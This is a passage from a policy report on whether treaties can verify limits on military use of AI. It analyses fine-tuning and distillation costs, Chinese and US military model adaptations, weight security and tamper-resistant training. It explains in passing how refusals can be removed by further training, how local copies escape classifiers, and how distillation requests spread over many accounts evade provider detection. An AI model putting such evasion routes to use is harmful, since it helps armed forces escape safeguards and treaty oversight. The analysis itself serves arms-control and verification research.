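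Developers may well make refusals firmer. Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that the tested requests violated its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on model updates covering drones. But a treaty rule requiring human approval for each attack would still let AI find targets, so a model that refused to find any targets would block uses that the treaty allows. If the model refused only when nobody had approved the attack, it would have to rely on the user's claim that someone had.

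Some safeguards are separate from the model. For example, AI companies can run classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. No classifier blocked any request in the Vals AI study, however. Once an army runs the weights on its own computers, a classifier on the company's servers no longer screens its requests or the model's answers. The army can also try to remove the model's refusals by further training, which is one of the cheaper kinds of specialisation.

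A record of refusal training would still be useful in an investigation. If a model turns out to have helped with a forbidden attack, the Verifier will want to know whether somebody removed its safeguards or they were too weak to begin with. Baker and colleagues mention that a model's training history can reveal this, while testing a public product can't.

The Vals AI researchers also worry that an army could use a general-purpose model indirectly, by having it label large amounts of battlefield footage and then training a separate targeting system on those labels. The general-purpose model would never be used in a weapon, and its training record would contain no trace of the targeting system it helped create.

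### Why uranium is easier to control

Shavit draws encouragement from the considerable success of nuclear inspectors, who also deal with a technology that has peaceful and military uses. The same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for power stations and for bombs, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has helped limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while many more use nuclear power. But uranium has two properties that help inspectors and that model weights lack.

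Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, which is one physical sign of what it could be used for. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power stations contains 3–5%, and uranium for weapons typically contains around 90%. A state with a store of 90% uranium isn't necessarily building a bomb, since some submarine reactors use similar fuel, but it would need to explain why it has it. Uranium at 4% can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment. By contrast, if a transport ministry and an army use copies of the same AI model to count vehicles, no measurement of the model's weights could tell an inspector which copy is the army's.

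The other property is that inspectors can account for uranium by quantity. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors regularly check the accounts by measuring the material and keeping the sites under surveillance, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes. Take a store of highly enriched uranium that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg:

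500 + 100 − 80 = 520 kg

If the inspectors find only 495 kg, 25 kg is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats that amount as possibly enough to make a bomb.

Suppose an officer copies a model's weights from a declared server to an undeclared one. The original stays where it was, so the account still balances. A hash can confirm that the file on the declared server is the approved model, but it cannot show how many other copies exist.

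AI chips are a better counterpart to uranium than model weights are, because states can't copy chips and inspectors can count them. That is why the nuclear comparison supports limits on training more than limits on use. Every additional bomb needs more uranium, but an army can put its model on another thousand drones without training it again, as long as it has computers that can run the copies.

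Nuclear accounting has had failures too. Baker recounts that an earlier inspection system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. In each case the inspectors missed, the state abandoned the programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon. Producing nuclear material takes time, which gives others a chance to discover the programme, whereas a copied model is ready to use as soon as the transfer finishes.

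## What it costs to adapt an existing model for military work

A copied model will run at once, but it may not do military work well. A language model may not know how a particular army writes its orders, and a vision model trained on street scenes may miss a tank under a camouflage net. To improve performance, an army can retrain all of the model's weights, train a small set of extra weights, use the model's answers to train another model, or leave the model unchanged and connect it to military documents and tools.

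### How each method works

In full fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on new examples, such as pages of a field manual, and every weight can change. Each token takes as much computation as it did in the original training, but memory is often the bigger obstacle. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores each weight along with its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 320 GB, four times the memory of an H100 chip.

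Engineers can avoid most of that by freezing the original weights and training a few new ones beside them. The best-known way to do this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, or tables of weights. Suppose that one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

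W′ = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, engineers train only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W. The computation falls by only a third, from about six operations per parameter for each token to four, because every example still has to pass through the frozen weights. But the 20-billion-parameter model now needs little more memory than the 40 GB its weights take up at two bytes each, so training fits on one chip. However, a model often learns less this way when there is a lot of new material.

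Both methods require the weights of the model that the army wants to change. Engineers can distil a stronger model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) using only the teacher's answers. Elbaum (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that this works even when the teacher's owner keeps its weights secret.

A civilian example shows how simple the procedure can be. In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) trained small models to describe computer code in one sentence. They sent about 2.15 million pieces of public Java code to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each with the same one-line instruction, collected the replies within a month, and trained the small models on them. The version they recommend has 350 million parameters, runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and came close to GPT-3.5 at this one task.

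Running the teacher model can account for most of the computation in distillation. If a teacher with 100 billion parameters generates 100 million tokens, that takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a 350-million-parameter student on those tokens takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a hundredth as much. When the teacher is a commercial service, it runs on the owner's chips and the customer pays a fee. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, assumed a price of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. At that price, the 100 million tokens would cost $1,000.

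The last method involves no training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a set of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the request, and the model bases its answer on them. A model can also use tools. For example, it might write a database query for a unit's last known position, which another program runs before returning the result. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a product from EdgeRunner AI that uses retrieval on a soldier's own laptop. The user selects a document and asks a question, and the program shows the answer with links to the passages it used.

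An army can adapt a hosted model for military work without access to its weights, but it must then send its questions and documents to another organization's servers. To keep that data on its own computers, it needs the weights.

| Method | Computation for a 20-billion-parameter model | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | About 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, over several chips | Examples of the new task, usually with some general text | Weights |
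| Training added weights on 100 million tokens | About 8 × 10^18 FLOP, possibly on one chip | The same | Weights |
| Distillation into this model, using 100 million tokens of replies | About 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, plus the teacher's work | Questions for the teacher | The teacher's answers and the student's weights |
| Connecting the unchanged model to documents and tools | About 5 × 10^14 FLOP per question | Documents in searchable form | A hosted service or the weights |

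The last figure uses FitzGerald and colleagues' assumption that the model reads about 10,900 tokens and writes about 2,600 in a typical exchange. It equals little more than a second of work for one chip.

### Eight hours on one chip

The figure for full fine-tuning comes from the same formula as the cap on training:

6 × (2 × 10^10 parameters) × (10^8 tokens) = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

1.2 × 10^19 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 30,000 seconds ≈ 8 hours

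10^25 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 800,000

So the job takes one chip about eight hours at the speed assumed earlier, and uses about 1/800,000 of the computation the cap allows. Because of the memory it needs, engineers would more likely use eight chips for an hour.

A real project came very close to this estimate. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, to military subjects. The researchers worked at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which paid for most of the work. They collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed forces and the Pentagon, and had about 107 million tokens after removing duplicates and poor-quality text. They added ten million tokens of ordinary web text so that the model would not forget its general knowledge. Training on this mixture took about two hours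 on two Nvidia B200 chips.

The formula gives about 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP in 14,400 chip-seconds, or 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. The B200 can in theory run several times faster, so a more efficient team could have finished sooner.

After training the model on the documents, Park and colleagues trained it to answer questions, using 255,000 military examples and a much larger number of general ones, and then to favour better answers over worse ones. The whole programme took about 166 chip-hours, on no more than three chips at a time. If the later stages ran at the same speed as the first, the total was about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/40,000 of the cap. This excludes the computation used by the other models that wrote and filtered the examples.

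Failed attempts also use compute. FitzGerald and colleagues carried out more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with a final training set of 1.6 million records. They do not state the total number of tokens, but they packed the records into sequences of 4,096 tokens. If every record had filled a whole sequence, and each of 40 runs had gone through the data ten times, the total would have been about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the cap. The true figure must be far lower, because most of the runs went through the data once and gpt-oss-20b uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for any one token.

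These costs are low because another developer has already paid to train the base model. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For the eight-billion-parameter version, that took roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 7,000 times what Park and colleagues added. Their work would fall far below the European Commission's threshold for a significant modification, which is a third of the original computation. The base model is also under the cap of 10^25 FLOP, so a state could produce the adapted model without exceeding the cap at any step.

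### What fine-tuning achieved

Park and colleagues wrote 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open questions from documents they had kept out of the training data. One question asks why an artillery unit can postpone surveying its positions while GPS is working. The general score in the table is each model's average on the same five standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and truthfulness.

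| Model | Military, multiple choice | Military, open questions | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before adaptation | 72.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| After two hours of training on documents | 78.5 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Salute-LLM, the final version | 86.0 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, unadapted | 78.1 | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5, unadapted | 92.2 | 72.3 | 82.0 |

After two hours of training on two chips, the small model matched one almost four times its size on the multiple-choice questions, and after the full programme it did much better than the larger model. But Salute-LLM still did worse than GPT-5, which was already a year old when the study appeared. GPT-5 may have had some advantage, because the researchers also used it to decide which questions were good enough to keep.

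FitzGerald and colleagues make the bolder claim that EdgeRunner 20B, their fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, matches GPT-5 on military tasks while running on a laptop. The company wrote four tests, covering infantry and other combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Three experienced US Army officers vetted three of them, and a former Army cyber specialist wrote the fourth. Another AI model marked the answers.

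GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 27% lower than GPT-5's on combat arms and 5% lower on general knowledge, but 32% higher on medicine and 39% higher on cyber operations. Only the difference on general knowledge was statistically significant. Across all four tests and three settings, EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better than GPT-5 in three comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

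A tie on these tests is weak evidence that the models are equally good. The cyber test has only 142 questions, so an error rate 39% higher could still count as a tie. On the military questions, the company compared its model with GPT-5 rather than the original gpt-oss-20b, so the results don't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. The company keeps the tests secret, citing national security, although members of the US military may ask to audit them.

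The evidence on hardware is stronger. The underlying model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 23 tokens per second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a more powerful MacBook Pro, both faster than most people read. It runs without a network connection, so soldiers could use it even when an enemy is jamming their communications or bombing data centres.

### What Chinese military researchers have published

The first widely reported Chinese case was ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that six researchers built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, to handle intelligence and support operational decisions. Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

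The researchers used 100,000 records of military dialogue. At a generous 500 tokens per record, one pass through that data would take less than three hours on a single chip. They reported that ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or whether anyone was using the system. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much. Meta had an interest in downplaying the matter, but the published results gave no good reason to think she was wrong.

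Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised, but it had few ways to stop people who already had the weights. The Singapore research school RSIS (2025) notes that Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence.

Much broader evidence appeared in July 2026. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found that researchers linked to the PLA and other military institutions were using distillation widely. According to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, gave Reuters material it had compiled, and its analyst Sunny Cheung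 had studied more than 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the papers and found about two dozen further cases with military links.

The clearest case of using an American model comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how members of the unit used replies from GPT-3.5 to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters to summarise code. Their reason was that many organisations cannot send their code to an outside company. Reuters calls the unit a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because units whose numbers begin with 96 do.

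It is unclear how the unit handled secret code. Aaj TV says the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, which is exactly what the unit's paper was meant to avoid. The paper's abstract follows Su and McMillan's almost sentence by sentence and gives the same model size. If the unit also followed their method, GPT-3.5 saw only public code, and the secret code went to the small model afterwards. The small model is a useful tool for programmers, though far from a weapon. Cheung quotes the unit's finding that its summaries were not significantly different from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision.

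Two other cases in the Reuters review are closer to the battlefield. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described distilling an image-processing model until it was small enough for a drone. The drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even after losing contact with its operator. In a study published in early 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Science (the body behind ChatBIT) used distillation to run a target-recognition model on tactical hardware. They tested it in simulated sea operations involving drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

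The review does not name the teacher model in either case. Distillation is a standard way to shrink a model, and the teacher may well have been the researchers' own. So these two papers are good evidence that Chinese military researchers can fit recognition software onto small computers, but not that they did it by distilling models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cheung finds that most of the published work on public security distils Chinese models, though some of those may themselves have been distilled from American ones.

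Cheung considers step-by-step reasoning the most valuable ability to copy, because it is the most expensive to develop and the one in which American laboratories have the clearest lead. One of the papers describes how a team from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police went about copying it. The team asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, each question eight times, corrected the weaker replies by hand, and reported a large improvement in its own model.

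But copied reasoning does not always help. FitzGerald and colleagues had a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, write out reasoning for all of their training examples. In every comparison, the model trained on that reasoning did worse than one trained without it. They suspect this was because they were teaching the model military facts, for which plain questions and answers worked best. An army that wants a model to plan a campaign might get more from copied reasoning than one that wants it to look up a procedure.

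### Published research and systems in service

None of these publications shows that an armed force is using an adapted model in combat. The Academy of Military Science tested its target recognition in a simulation, and ChatBIT's developers left open whether it was in service. Park and colleagues rule out using Salute-LLM in real operations. EdgeRunner 20B is part of a commercial product for soldiers, but FitzGerald and colleagues report test results, not any military unit's experience with it.

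The evidence from China is also out of date. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between an experiment and its publication in a Chinese journal, so the papers mostly concern the American models of 2023 and 2024. Because of secrecy, military laboratories are also unlikely to publish their best work. For both reasons, Cheung treats the papers as a minimum estimate of what Chinese institutions can do. That is sensible for judging technical skill, but a laboratory result can overstate what an army has, because many research projects are never deployed. Cheung allows for this, describing distilled models as already in use or proposed for use, and their role in Chinese AI as important but not decisive.

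The more important finding for an arms control agreement may be that a handful of researchers with two or three rented chips could repeat most of these projects. The Verifier could not expect to learn about such work from electricity bills or chip purchases, and it could infer very little from the absence of published papers.

### What cheap adaptation leaves out

Fine-tuning a model in eight hours still requires the right data. Park and colleagues trained their model on public documents, nearly all of them American and in English, so it contains much less information about how other armies fight and none about classified procedures. Training a model for a drone requires pictures of the vehicles the enemy is using now, taken by that drone's camera in the right season. Elbaum recommends that the Pentagon continually feed its models fresh data from the theatre of war. The need for current data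 favours armies that are already fighting or that watch their rivals closely, since they collect such pictures every day. An army without these pictures can fine-tune a model just as cheaply, but has to use worse data.

Fine-tuning also takes some skill, even though the software is free. FitzGerald and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, had to be very low. On the test of general military knowledge, one run had an error rate 13% above the final model's, while an otherwise similar run with a learning rate ten times higher had one 128% above it. Park and colleagues found that the mixture of data also mattered. When they left out the general examples at the question-answering stage, the average on general tests fell from 61.7 to 56.0, and the model did worse on the military questions too. Mistakes like these waste a few hours of chip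 time, so an army can tolerate many of them, provided that its tests are good enough to reveal them.

Good tests are scarce. Park and colleagues looked at four existing military tests for language models and could use none of them, because the owners restricted access or had not released a usable version. They had to write their own, as EdgeRunner AI did, so both models were tested on questions written by their own developers. The questions mostly ask what a manual or a news report contains. A high score is good evidence that a model knows the material, but poor evidence that an officer can rely on it when reports are late, contradictory or faked by the enemy.

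Even these tests showed that letting EdgeRunner 20B reason for longer made it worse at battlefield medicine. Its error rate rose from 32% above GPT-5's medium-setting result to 52% above it. The model's good scores on general military knowledge did not reveal this problem, so without a separate medical test, a medic might discover it only while treating a patient.

The next step after testing is integration. Elbaum believes that American military superiority depends on having the best models, but regards access to them as only a necessary condition, since the armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy them. Integrating a target-recognition model means connecting it to a camera, a navigation system and perhaps a weapon, making sure a battery can power it, and training crews to notice when it is wrong. This work can easily cost more than the fine-tuning, and a count of FLOP doesn't include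 it.

Adaptation adds little general ability, which is the limit that matters most for a cap on training. In the SALUTE results, the score on military multiple-choice questions rose by 14 points while the general average fell by half a point. EdgeRunner 20B also scored about the same as gpt-oss-20b on general tests. Su and McMillan cite earlier research showing that a small model can copy a large one at a particular task but does badly on requests unlike its training examples. In the Reuters review, Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, similarly describes distillation as a transfer of selected capabilities that does not free anyone from dependence on frontier AI.

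How restrictive this is depends on the task. A small adapted model can do narrow tasks well, such as recognising vehicles, summarising code and answering questions about doctrine. Coordinating a campaign across several fronts is probably not a narrow task, and an army that wants a model for it has to start with a much stronger one.

An army also doesn't have to stay with the model it started from. Once it has collected and cleaned its training data, it can reuse that data on the next open-weight release. At the speed assumed here, upgrading from one 20-billion-parameter model to a better one of the same size would take another eight chip-hours.

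## Whether fine-tuning and distillation can be checked

Harack and colleagues distinguish two aims in verifying changes to models. One is to verify that any modification made on particular hardware follows the rules. The other is to verify that nobody modifies a particular model against the rules, on any hardware.

Checking fine-tuning on declared hardware needs few new methods. Suppose a state declares a cluster of 64 chips and promises not to use it to fine-tune models for targeting. The Prover can commit to its weights and data beforehand, and a trusted cluster can repeat parts of the work, much as for a large training run. Harack and colleagues also describe "greenlighting", in which the chips stay locked until the Prover has shown that its training plan obeys the rules. This would suit fine-tuning, since an eight-hour job may finish before an inspector looks at it. But these checks cover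 only the 64 declared chips, and the state's army may have others.

Watching a model is harder, because the claim that nobody has modified it covers every copy. If inspectors guard nine copies and an officer has a tenth, clean records for the nine don't show whether the tenth has been modified. The Verifier has to know from the start that no copy has gotten out, or that a copy would be useless to anyone who wanted to modify it. It can't wait until it suspects a violation and then look for copies, because a copy can fit on a memory stick and making one leaves no mark on the original.

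### A limit on the size of fine-tuning

A treaty could also limit how much further training anyone may do, without restricting copies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would ban training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning, with more than 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the state would have to give the treaty's technical body access to the code and training data. Smaller runs would need no approval.

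The limit is lower for post-training because many models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP when the draft appeared, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop people from using these models, but think they can prevent large modifications. To close a loophole, the draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

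Under the European Union's rule on modified models, a firm that uses more than a third of the original training computation must complete paperwork but isn't banned from making the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* keeps the same figure and adds that the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. If a firm can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) conceded that few modifications might reach the limit at the time and called the rule primarily forward-looking. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the rule matters here only as a template for a treaty.

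| Job or limit | FLOP | Multiple of the first job |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1 |
| All training stages of Salute-LLM, the South Korean military model | 2.3 × 10^20 | 19 |
| Scher and colleagues: approval needed | 10^22 | 830 |
| Scher and colleagues: post-training banned | 10^23 | 8,300 |
| EU: duties for modifying Qwen3-8B, the base of Salute-LLM | 5.7 × 10^23 | 47,000 |
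| Scher and colleagues: new training banned | 10^24 | 83,000 |

Salute-LLM's developers could have used 43 times as much computation before they needed approval. The more than 40 fine-tuning runs behind EdgeRunner 20B would probably have gone unnoticed too. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best settings, so inspectors might count those runs together. But 40 runs of one pass through the data each would still total less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

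States could agree on a lower limit, but they would have to enforce it. To catch the first job in the table, the limit would have to be below what one chip can do in a working day. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their draft therefore leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at the speed assumed earlier it could finish about 46 of the eight-hour jobs a day.

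Unregistered clusters could exceed the higher limits as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, they would reach the threshold for the ban on post-training in 73 days. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer linking several small clusters over ordinary internet connections. Two clusters of 16 chips, with hardware costing about $1.6 million, could exceed even the 10^24 limit within two years. Rahman studied pre-training because it is the hardest phase to spread over several sites, and considers fine-tuning easier. Rahman suggests countermeasures including whistleblowers, chip tracking, financial investigations and a rule that owners register clusters with a lot of memory as well as fast ones.

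A limit on post-training would still make it riskier for an army to improve a public model's general abilities on a large scale, which is what Scher and colleagues want to prevent. But it would not limit military adaptation. An army could train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion more tokens before it needed approval, over 150 times as many as Salute-LLM's developers had in military documents. Connecting an unchanged model to maps and databases would not count toward the limit.

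### Keeping the weights in a few secured places

The most direct way to control every copy of a model is to let very few exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. Harack and colleagues describe sites that either have no outside network connection or have recording equipment on every connection. The developer may keep the model or transfer it securely to another institution. Verified hardware could also keep the weights encrypted, with the Prover and the Verifier each holding a key, so a stolen file would be useless without both keys.

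Slow connections would help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link can carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips in different groups would need to train a model together. Harack and colleagues mention one megabit per second as a possible limit. At that speed, the 200 GB of weights in a 100-billion-parameter model would take over 18 days to copy:

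(2 × 10^11 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ (10^6 bits per second) = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

That gives the guards time to notice a theft, but it does nothing about fine-tuning inside the group, because the military projects with known hardware needed only two or three chips. The Verifier would also have to check what the 128 chips were doing.

Under a treaty, the Verifier must protect model weights from outsiders, as companies usually do, and also from their owner, who may want to pass a copy to an army laboratory. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides inspect and monitor the data centre, but they note that building even an ordinary one to the necessary standard involves security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

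None of this can bring back a model that is already public. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw an open model. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that has released open models itself. After a release, they write, the developer can no longer see who is using the model or trace misuse to its source. They find some reassurance in the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest open models, which limits the risk of misuse mostly to well-resourced groups, but that is little reassurance here because the groups in question are armies.

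By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Harack and colleagues consider a strict rule that would control the copies of approved models and forbid inspected data centres to run any others, but they doubt it would be practical while so many people rely on open models. The rule would keep secretly modified models off the hardware that inspectors can see, but it would not stop them from running elsewhere, such as on a laptop in a command post.

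### Models that resist modification

If fine-tuning could not give a model forbidden abilities, stray copies would matter much less. Harack and colleagues' standard for such a model is that fine-tuning it should take roughly as much computation as pre-training a model of similar size. They cite experiments from 2024 that had some success, but think the idea needs much more work before anyone can rely on it against a highly capable adversary.

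Research since then has not come close to that standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that the most resistant methods for removing knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of determined fine-tuning. Keeping the dangerous material out of pre-training works better. In one experiment, leaving out texts about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant as the standard protections that developers add later did.

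According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), strict filtering has proved more durable than any other safeguard so far, and O'Brien and colleagues found that undoing it took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. That is a lot by the standards of this research, but if a 20-billion-parameter model needed the same number of tokens, one chip could process them in about 25 hours. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues, however, that the filtering may have contributed little or nothing to the measured resistance.

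In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. They trained models with up to about one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. First they removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without these restrictions.

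The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, compared with about 100,000 after filtering alone. The method worked better on larger models, multiplying the necessary fine-tuning by three in the smallest and by 20 in the largest, with little damage to general ability. If the trend continues, larger models could become considerably harder to modify.

They would have to become far harder. For a model of that size, training on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or half a minute on one chip at the speed assumed here. Pre-training used 20.6 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, which is almost 10,000 times as many. This comparison slightly understates how well the method works, because the restricted model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one when Glarou and Jaggi stopped fine-tuning. But they stopped at 0.08% of the length of pre-training, and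 Harack and colleagues' standard is about 100%.

The two figures for filtering, 305 million tokens and 100,000, come from different models and different definitions of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a problem across the field, because researchers choose different attacks and measures, and offers a common set of tests. A treaty would need a similar set, because a state can't certify that a model resists modification until the parties agree on how to measure that resistance.

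Military use adds a difficulty that better methods may not remove. These experiments try to suppress a distinct field of knowledge, such as biological hazards, which most users can do without. But military targeting draws on ordinary abilities, such as recognising vehicles, that civilian users need too. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether developers can block fine-tuning on some topics and allow it on others. If they had to block all of it, the model would lose much of its value, and its users couldn't correct hazards that they discovered later. A full block would also hinder inspectors, who sometimes fine-tune a model to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

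### What a provider can see of distillation

Distillation gets around controls on model weights, and it can be very cheap. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that reproduced a stronger model's ability to follow instructions for $600, compared with the $82,000 it had cost to train Meta's Llama.

If the teacher is a closed model, its provider has the best chance of noticing distillation. Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can see which account sent it, when, from what network address, and who paid. It can also read the request and the answer, unless it has promised a customer not to keep them. Someone collecting training data may send a huge number of similar requests at a steady pace, day and night, whereas a person using the model for work asks varied questions and follows up on the answers.

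Su and McMillan sent GPT-3.5 an average of roughly 50 requests a minute for a month for their code-summarising models, a rate that would be easy to spot in a single account. If the requests were spread over 1,000 accounts, each account would send 72 a day, no more than a busy programmer might. The provider would then have to connect the accounts, for example by a shared payment method or by requests that follow the same template.

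Even a clear pattern doesn't establish the purpose of the requests, because a company that sorts customer complaints or tests software may also send millions of similar ones. The provider can ask the customer for an explanation, slow the account down or close it, but it can't see the student model, and answers the customer has already saved remain usable. If the provider is in a different country from the army, the Verifier learns about the pattern only if the provider or its government reports it. If an army runs an open-weight teacher on its own computers, there is no outside provider to observe it.

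The Verifier could instead look for the student's training run, but the run can be so small that it may be very hard to find. Training a 350-million-parameter student on 100 million tokens of a teacher's answers takes about nine minutes on one chip and uses a fifty-thousandth of the computation at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. A 20-billion-parameter student would reach that threshold only after training on about 83 billion tokens, which would cost $830,000 at $10 per million tokens.

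A distillation run also would not look unusual to an inspector who found it. Harack and colleagues point out that distillation can use standard algorithms and ordinary amounts of computing, so only the origin of the data is different. A Prover might have to show where its data came from, but the Verifier could check this only with a record of everything that every large model had written. Harack and colleagues call this task gargantuan and probably infeasible. They think it is more practical for the rules to assume that developers will use distillation, and for states to adjust their limits as its effects become clearer.

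### Models that are still closed

A treaty could at most discourage very large modifications to weights that are already public. A Verifier could do more with an unreleased model, provided that control begins before training ends, because each checkpoint saved during training is a usable model and a leaked checkpoint can't be recalled.

If every copy of the model stayed in a few inspected data centres, the Verifier could check development and use together. Anyone modifying the model would have to use hardware that the Verifier already watches, where the chips could stay locked until the plan passed inspection. The Verifier would see even an eight-hour job, because it would control access to the weights and wouldn't have to detect the job by its size. An army could still adapt the hosted model for permitted work by submitting training examples, which a trusted cluster would check for forbidden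 ones.

The army could still distill a model, but only through an account that somebody could monitor. Closing suspicious accounts would make distillation slower and more expensive, which is useful when models improve every few months.

How long such control remains useful depends on what other developers publish. *TamperBench* reports that the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, so an army that can't get a closed model may be able to get a comparable open one within a year. To gain more time, states would have to agree on which models developers may release. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should set stricter safety limits for an open release than for a closed one, because it can't take an open release back. Their framework is guidance for developers on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A treaty on military use would need its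 own test for releases, and general-purpose models that are good at reading maps and reports might fail it.

Governments also have reasons to keep new models closed. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to arrange a period of exclusive access to breakthrough models before companies release them, so that American forces can adapt them first. This would require much the same protection against theft as a treaty would, but the military would have each model from the first day. A rival would accept the arrangement as compliance only if its own inspectors could track the military's copies.

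## Checking military use in data centres

An army that wants help planning a campaign, sifting intelligence reports or ranking targets will usually choose a large model, which runs on servers, whereas a model small enough for a drone can run almost anywhere. Anthropic says American national security agencies use its Claude models for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. These should be the easiest military uses to check, because inspectors can attach equipment to the servers, much as they would to check training, and the servers can record every request and answer.

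### Why use is harder to check than training

Even so, Harack and colleagues give four reasons why rules on deployment are harder to verify than rules on development:

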